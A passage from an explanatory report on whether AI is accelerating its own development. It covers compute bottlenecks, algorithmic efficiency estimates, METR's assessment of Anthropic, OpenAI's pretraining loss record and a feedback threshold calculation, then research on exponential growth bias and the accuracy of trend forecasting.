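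Neither answer is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments never changed, though it is one of the two quantities the second estimate compares. They say this estimate could be badly wrong. The first has better data behind it, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing were the right measure.

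Continued acceleration therefore depends largely on whether researchers need large experiments. Better researchers might choose their tests more carefully, or use small models to predict how large ones would behave. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but show that a fixed advantage isn't enough. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests, but then it faces the same limit. To escape it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

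A bottleneck can also allow a large speed-up before it takes hold. Suppose labour accounts for half of research costs and computing power is fixed. Jones and Tonetti's formula from the previous section then implies that unlimited AI labour would only double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, but would raise it about 500-fold at 0.9. Acceleration would eventually stop in both cases, but at 0.9 it could continue for years first. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

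More chips would ease the shortage, but only after the delays in the chip loops. Until they arrived, companies would have to divide their computers between running AI researchers, carrying out their experiments and training the next model. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out experiments, so its figure of 49 per cent doesn't account for this problem.

### Do better algorithms depend on bigger computers?

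Past gains in efficiency may have depended on growing computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, finds that some of the most important improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. They include the switch to the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

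According to Tadepalli's summary of their results, the improvements they studied made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700. Any laboratory would have gained the remaining factor of 2.6, whatever the size of its computers.

The choice of figure for efficiency growth has a large effect on r. Efficiency that doesn't depend on scale grew at about 0.09 a year. Dividing this by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff gives efficiency returns of about 0.1, far too low for acceleration. An estimate from the falling price of running models gives about 1.4. Tadepalli combines these and two other estimates to get the 1.07. Tadepalli also calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other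 inputs combined.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could make it harder both to benefit from new algorithms and to discover them. A method that helps only in very large training runs can look useless in a small test.

This is a serious objection to relying on past efficiency gains, since laboratories made them while their computers were growing rapidly. But progress at a fixed scale would not necessarily slow to the rate of the scale-independent improvements. Leading laboratories already have very large computers, so a new method that works only at that size would give them its full benefit immediately. With fixed computing power, they would lose the further gains that old methods bring as runs get larger. It is hard to tell from history how many new methods they could still find at a constant scale, because they have never had to work that way for long.

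## Is AI progress accelerating now?

On most measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before. Test scores began to rise faster when companies introduced reasoning models, and internal records from Anthropic and OpenAI show a further speed-up in 2026. It is less clear how much of this comes from AI helping with its own development. A rough calculation from September 2026 put this feedback at a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

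### Reasoning models and test scores

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The first reasoning models came out in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether the pace of progress changed around then.

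Progress can appear to change pace just because of when particular models were released, so the researchers ran a forecasting test. They used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined score from several mathematics tests, and a score from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, they fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, using data up to a certain date, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. They repeated this, adding one observation at a time.

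Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well. This matters for the feedback argument because two straight lines mean that the pace changed once, while an upward-bending curve means that it keeps rising.

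A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML, so that test showed no sign of acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the trend. The measures that show acceleration come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

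This speed-up is poor evidence of feedback, because it began with a new training method when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. It looks more like Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, in which a new method takes over as progress from an old one slows.

### Time horizons

Growth in METR's time horizons has also sped up, but the size of the speedup depends on where the trend starts. In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the doubling time was about three and a half months, or nearly 11-fold growth a year. Tadepalli's doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 implies about sevenfold growth a year.

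The measured increase also depends on the chosen success rate. At a 50 per cent success rate, the horizon rose 82 per cent, from 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. At an 80 per cent success rate, it rose only 27 per cent, from 55 to 70 minutes.

By then METR had almost run out of tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that 12 hours is close to the longest horizon METR could measure, because tasks become more expensive to build and check as they get longer. Near that limit, solving about 6 per cent more of the tasks doubles the horizon, so a few faulty tasks or lucky runs that shift the share solved by 3 per cent would change the horizon by about 40 per cent. We can therefore learn little from time horizons about the rest of 2026, when AI's help with research should have mattered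 most.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so public tests can be late to show a change of pace. Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, study its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took a team equal to about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models.

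METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the old trend was about 15.

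The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

People also disagree about how much of the rise came in a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could support the view that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at its old pace. The unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that view, and including them raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. Mythos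 is reportedly in a larger class than Anthropic's earlier models, so a one-time move to bigger models could explain part of the doubling.

METR guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

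Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter anyway, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 80 per cent is therefore a judgement by well-informed people rather than a measurement like the 1.9.

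Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its progress had been rising. In April 2026 the company said AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. In August, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its public report described a significant speed-up that still fell short of doubling. The private version gave a central estimate of just under twofold, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

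### OpenAI's pretraining record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) for tracking AI progress by how well models predict text. The OpenAI post gives measurements for the company's models back to GPT-3.5.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability of q, its loss on that token is −ln q. The average loss over a test text is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. The summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent.

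Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. The figures are all for the same test set, which comes from OpenAI's own code and was kept out of training. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This is surprising because each further cut in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before, so the curve should flatten if computing power grows steadily.

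The factor of seven partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the fitted rate of 0.022 a year but only about six months at the new rate. After GPT-4, pretraining at OpenAI barely improved. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

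Progress can stall and then recover without any feedback. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, once the company solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, on computers that had become much larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw treats this as the default explanation, not a certain one. That seems fair, and it makes the factor of seven weak evidence that AI sped up the research.

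The measurements also have problems. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, the change could have hidden some of the progress made in 2024 and made the later fall look more sudden. The test also consists of OpenAI's code, so a model trained on more code in the same style would do better on it without improving as much elsewhere.

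Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own falling loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, that loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52 per cent as fast as for the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. By that estimate, about half of recent progress came from something other than better prediction.

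Together, the two records suggest that OpenAI sped up in different ways at different times. From 2024, reinforcement learning raised test scores while the loss hardly changed. In 2026, pretraining also began to improve again.

### How much does AI speed up researchers?

If feedback is behind the recent acceleration, AI must be making researchers more productive. The best-known experiment on this found that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent.

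The slowdown result is out of date, because the programmers used tools that predate today's coding agents. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described newer data that suggested AI had become more helpful for developers' speed, but the experiment had also become harder to run. Many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so they tended not to submit the ones where it helped most.

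Most recent figures come from asking people, so the gap between belief and measurement still matters. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these figures. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times in the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview. In an earlier Anthropic document, the median gain for heavy users was two times and the mean was over three. The forum user wunan refused to believe those earlier figures because of the 2025 trial.

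In that trial, programmers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be 2.7-fold. We have no reason to expect the same error with different people and tools, but the calculation shows how far off a survey could be.

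People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, because they never do it both ways. Some of the work they now do quickly may also be work they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand, as with the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. METR therefore asked separately in its survey about the speed of work and its value.

METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers.

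Some evidence comes from comparing AI with human researchers, rather than from people's impressions of their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Recent models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still do poorly on complex debugging. These results are consistent with AI helping a great deal with parts of research and much less with the rest.

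### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubled pace doesn't show that acceleration will sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for that as a product of three numbers:

r · e · c > 1

- r is the returns to research. They estimate that AI algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a given result takes a third of the computing power, while research effort has also tripled each year. So r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
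- e is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch index. Effort here includes the work that AI does.
- c is the number of index points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. They put it at 6.5, from the historical relation between training compute and scores. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.

With r = 1 and c = 6.5, growth accelerates if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Suppose efficiency triples. The index rises by 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points, and at 15 per cent a point, compounded, research effort triples too. At r = 1, that is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model raised the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15 per cent.

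To estimate the actual value of e, they begin with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies couldn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If the gain rose from nothing to four times over those 16 points, then

e = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent a point. The product of the three numbers is then 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because the fourfold gain comes from self-reports and because faster engineers don't speed up every part of research. If the true gain was twofold, e is only about 4 per cent.

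The estimate could also be too low for the present, since it is an average over more than a year. Suppose engineers were only 1.2 times as fast as at the start after the first 8 of those 16 points, and four times as fast as at the start after all 16. Each of the last 8 points would then have increased their speed by 15 per cent, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect e to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

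The threshold is just as uncertain. Several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve each give a different r. In the next table, the growth of research effort stays at threefold a year and c stays at 6.5.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | pretraining, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
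| 3 times | pretraining, the figure they use | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | all stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | all stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

An increase of 9 per cent a point is already enough with the highest estimate, but far too little with the lowest. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, r falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 22 per cent.

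METR's November assessment makes a higher value of e more plausible. It rests partly on measured test scores instead of engineers' impressions, and its estimate of AI's contribution is larger than many people expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. A laboratory that improves its models twice as fast also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so it must have more than doubled its research effort to keep up that pace.

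But the assessment doesn't show that the product is above 1. METR describes the period since October 2025 with a straight line, steeper than the old one. If acceleration were sustaining itself, the line should keep getting steeper, and one year of noisy scores isn't enough to show whether it does. The product could have risen from 0.56 to 0.9, which would still bring a large speed-up, but one that later fades.

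### A single step, more spending or feedback

The best case for a single step is a comment on METR's assessment by the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. When progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed in 2024, almost all of the change came from OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, when they also began to improve about twice as fast. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the leading models speeding up twice and reaching four times the original pace. Anthropic's speedup may have come later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI.

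METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 is compatible with this. The two accounts differ about 2026. If Anthropic only caught up with a training method, its scores should now follow a straight line at the new pace. If coding agents caused the speed-up, OpenAI's test scores should show a second break, since its staff also use such agents heavily. The fall in OpenAI's loss could be the start of one, but on gw's account the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up its stored research and spare computing power.

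A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over that time OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has 90 per cent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has risen. A chart of the best AI models can steepen in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

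The effect of higher spending is harder to separate from feedback. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but companies also spend on staff, experiments, data and running AI agents. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If that also holds for the largest models, a company could speed up its progress considerably by buying or preparing better data. AI might do some of that preparation, which would be feedback, or the company might just be spending more.

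The 100-fold rise in AI coding at OpenAI is ambiguous in the same way. The company is spending more on AI labour, but presumably it does so because the labour has become more useful. Better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a feedback loop through the economy. This loop can speed up progress for as long as money and chips are available, whereas feedback through research alone would be limited to a fixed budget.

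A company could separate the two by comparing the growth of its algorithms' efficiency with the growth of its total research inputs. If both growth rates have doubled, the returns to research haven't changed, and progress will slow when spending does. If efficiency growth has sped up while staff, computing power and data purchases have grown at their old rates, AI's help is a much more likely cause. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures, most of which are still secret. No public data exist on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research.

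Even real feedback may be temporary. AI is likely to help more with parts of training where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. If those parts use half the computing power in a training run, improving them alone can at most double the efficiency of the whole run. Unless AI also began to improve the other parts, progress would accelerate for a while and then slow down, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

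Experiments could measure the effect of AI more directly than trend lines can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same staff and computing power, and compare what they achieve over several months. Dividing the difference in their results by the gap between the two models on the index would give an estimate of the current value of e. A similar trial could vary teams' labour and computing power, though that would cost more. It would be cheaper to vary AI labour instead of human labour, and cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

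## Can a speed-up or slowdown be seen in advance?

Extending a steady trend predicts the next few years fairly well. But nobody has a reliable way to tell from a growth curve when growth will speed up or slow down, and most people predict less accurately than this method because they underestimate exponential growth.

### Exponential growth bias

Psychologists call this tendency exponential growth bias. In the first published experiment on it, in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue growing series by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarise the results in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. People continued the series at a constant percentage rate, but on a logarithmic scale that rate was usually less than a fifth of the true one. If a series doubles at every step, someone who uses a fifth of the true rate expects it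 to grow by about 15 per cent a step. After ten steps, that person expects fourfold growth, but the series has grown 1,024-fold. As the 1978 paper's title suggests, more data points didn't help.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, tested 569 American adults online and paid them for accurate answers. One question asked what $100 would be worth after 20 periods at 10 per cent interest per period. The answer is $673, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest will say $300. Participants had a week and could use any tools they liked. From ten such questions, Levy and Tasoff estimated each person's accuracy, *a*, using the formula

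perceived growth = (1 + a·i)^T + (1 − a)·i·T

where i is the interest rate and T the number of periods. At a = 1 the answer is correct, and at a = 0 growth is a straight line. A third of the participants scored exactly 0, and only 4 per cent were fully correct. The median was 0.53, which turns the $673 into about $375. Most participants could work out a percentage, since about three-quarters correctly answered a question with only one period. Their scores had no relation to their education.

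The error grows with the amount of compounding. A forecast that ignores compounding is 25 per cent too low after 20 periods of 5 per cent growth, and 55 per cent too low after 20 periods of 10 per cent growth. So the bias has little effect on forecasts of slow growth over short periods, but a large effect on forecasts that cover many doublings.

It also seems to affect household finances. American surveys in 1977 and 1983 asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. If the total is $1,200, the rate looks like 20 per cent but is about 35 per cent a year, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only during the first month. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences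 between households.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers could study how people judge exponential growth in something they cared about. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of five days in March 2020. The average estimates formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

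### What reduces the bias, and does it affect experts?

In a second experiment, Lammers and colleagues warned some participants that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, when they were doubling every three days. This short warning reduced the bias. In a third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Some also had to estimate the number at every three-day step. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who predicted only the final number.

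Presenting the data differently can also help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler and colleagues had 122 people extend epidemic curves. The participants' estimates fell furthest short on ordinary axes late in an outbreak, and were much closer on logarithmic axes. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people did considerably better when a series fell instead of rising. For instance, one could present population growth as the shrinking area of land per person. Even so, only about a quarter of those who saw falling numbers answered correctly.

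Levy and Tasoff gave some participants an interactive graph of how $100 grows at the relevant interest rates, but it made no difference. The 6 per cent who reported using an online calculator did much better, with a median accuracy of 0.96, though they may have been better at such questions anyway. Most people don't look for this kind of help. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (2017), a later laboratory experiment by Levy and Tasoff, found that people were too confident in their answers and in their ability to get the answers from a spreadsheet.

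Experts have the bias too, but less of it. Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, found that both groups clearly underestimated the effect of growth rates above 1 per cent. Payment for accuracy didn't help. One question, quoted in a blog post, *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, asked for the total growth produced by 25 years at 5 per cent, which is 238.64 per cent. About nine participants in ten answered too low, and only 10 to 15 per cent gave an answer between half and double the right figure. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, says that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

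These experiments test intuition, but professional forecasters usually calculate. The bias could explain why fast growth surprises the public, but it is a less convincing explanation for an expert's bad forecast. Correct arithmetic can also produce a bad forecast. Cases that double every three days grow 32-fold in fifteen days, but American Covid cases soon stopped doubling that fast, so a forecast that assumed they would continue to do so would have been far too high.

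### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Solar power is the best-known case of official forecasts being too low. Through much of the 2000s and 2010s, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published outlooks in which yearly solar installations levelled off or grew slowly. Installations kept growing fast, so each new outlook started from a higher level. The agency described its main scenarios as the results of existing or announced policies rather than predictions, but many readers used them as predictions.

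The fall in solar prices was already clear. Farmer and Lafond report in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) that solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Experts made the opposite mistake with nuclear power, underestimating its cost in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

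Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters to predict results for the following June. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from about 7 to about 13 per cent, but it reached 50 per cent. The same forecasters slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition programs can resist deliberately misleading pictures. Progress on a test depends partly on how many people work on it, and far more people were working on language models, the programs used for MATH, than on resistance to misleading pictures.

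METR's trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, also turned out too slow. In late 2025 CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reported that several leading models had reached their predicted task lengths one to three months early. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed about three months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, 13 to 15 months ahead of the seven-month trend. Even if the true horizon was half that rough measurement, the model was still at least six months early.

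Kurzweil's forecasting record depends heavily on who scores it. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 (86 per cent) correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong later scored predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and rated fewer than half of those for 2009 as true or mostly true and more than half of those for 2019 as false. Many of the predictions were loosely worded, and Kurzweil judged them generously.

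Kurzweil's prediction about computing power is easier to check because it is numerical. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, does about 8 × 10^13 calculations a second at ordinary precision and over 10^15 at the lowest precision it supports. That is 25 to 400 times less per dollar than he predicted. If calculations per dollar double every year, his prediction was five to nine years too early. Someone who extended the trend would have been right that computing would become much cheaper but wrong about the date.

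Processor clock speeds stopped following their trend. A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. The fastest Intel chips for personal computers went from 100 million steps a second in 1994 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every two years. Twenty more years at that rate would have taken them to nearly 4 trillion, but the fastest in 2024 ran at about 6 billion. Smaller transistors had once needed proportionally less power, so engineers could speed chips up without overheating them. That stopped being true in the mid-2000s. Transistor density kept rising, so anyone who watched only the number of transistors would have missed the change. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

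The doomsday formula for world population is another warning, since it worked for almost forty years and then failed badly. But people remember such cases because the forecasts were so wrong or the trend so impressive, so a fair test has to include forgotten forecasts too.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond ran such a test on cost records for 53 technologies. They pretended to be in some past year, extended the average trend of the previous five years, and compared the resulting forecast with what happened. They did this for every possible year, making 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

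They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock. The shocks last, so if a new process makes a product unexpectedly cheap this year, next year's change starts from the lower cost. For a forecast h years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected error is given by

(error ÷ size of a typical yearly shock)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

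The h in the second bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The h²/m comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with each year the forecaster extends the trend. The next table applies the formula to a technology with typical shocks of about 10 per cent a year.

| Years ahead | Typical error, using 5 yearly changes | Typical error, using 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
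| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 4.1 times | 2.0 times |

With more data, a forecaster can estimate the trend better but still can't foresee the shocks. In the real records, a year of unusually fast progress also tended to be followed by another, which makes errors grow somewhat faster than in the table. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula described the errors well, and they could attach probabilities to a forecast. They calculated, for instance, that solar modules had only about a 5 per cent chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

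Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. This may make AI's future level harder to forecast, but it matters less for forecasting when a technology will reach a given level. Dividing the error in the level by the speed of progress gives the error in the date. On the relationship that Farmer and Lafond found, costs that fall by 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale (about 40 per cent) have typical shocks of 0.40, while costs that fall by 0.05 a year have shocks of about 0.06. For a forecast five years ahead, based on 20 yearly changes, the typical error is about two years of progress for the fast technology and three for the slow one.

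The results cover only past changes in cost. Some of the records contain changes of trend. Farmer and Lafond found that these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts on average, but their method doesn't predict when one will happen. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They chose which to drop using the complete records, which a forecaster at the start wouldn't have had. The test therefore shows how well trends continue in technologies that improved, which makes forecasting look easier than it is for a new technology.

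### Is it an exponential or an S-curve?

Many technologies that grow exponentially will eventually level off, so we would like to spot an S-curve early. The proportional growth rate of an S-curve starts at k and falls as the level A approaches the ceiling K:

growth rate = k · (1 − A/K)

When the level reaches a tenth of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 90 per cent of what it was at the start. The level is only 10 per cent below that of an exponential curve with the same starting level and growth rate.

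| Share of the ceiling reached | Distance below the exponential | Further time to half the ceiling, in early doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

If a technology doubles every year and has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it will reach half the ceiling in a little over three years, and its growth rate will have halved by then.

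A gap of 10 per cent is hard to notice because a forecaster doesn't know the original exponential and has to estimate it from the same data. Suppose we have eleven perfect measurements of an S-curve, one per doubling, and the last is at a tenth of the ceiling. The best-fitting exponential grows about 1 per cent more slowly than the S-curve did at first, which accounts for most of the difference. It misses the last point by about 5 per cent and every other point by about 2 per cent or less. Few measures of technology are that precise, and estimates of AI's progress are much rougher.

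Forecasters can't work out the height of the ceiling from the early data either. If growth still looks exponential, the ceiling might be twenty times the present level or a million times. They can do better when they know the ceiling from another source, as biologists did when they knew roughly how long the genome was. A test scored in percentages also has a known ceiling, but it limits only the score. When GPT-6 Astra got 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, there was little room left for higher scores, but we can't infer from that how much further mathematical ability can rise.

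### Slowing down without stopping

Even after a curve visibly bends, its future can be unclear. In 2020 Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this problem with Spain's Covid epidemic. In their model, healthy people go into confinement at one rate and leave it at another, perhaps because they have essential jobs or break the rules. If each patient would infect R₀ people without a lockdown, the number under a long lockdown becomes

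R₀ × (rate of leaving) ÷ (rate of entering + rate of leaving)

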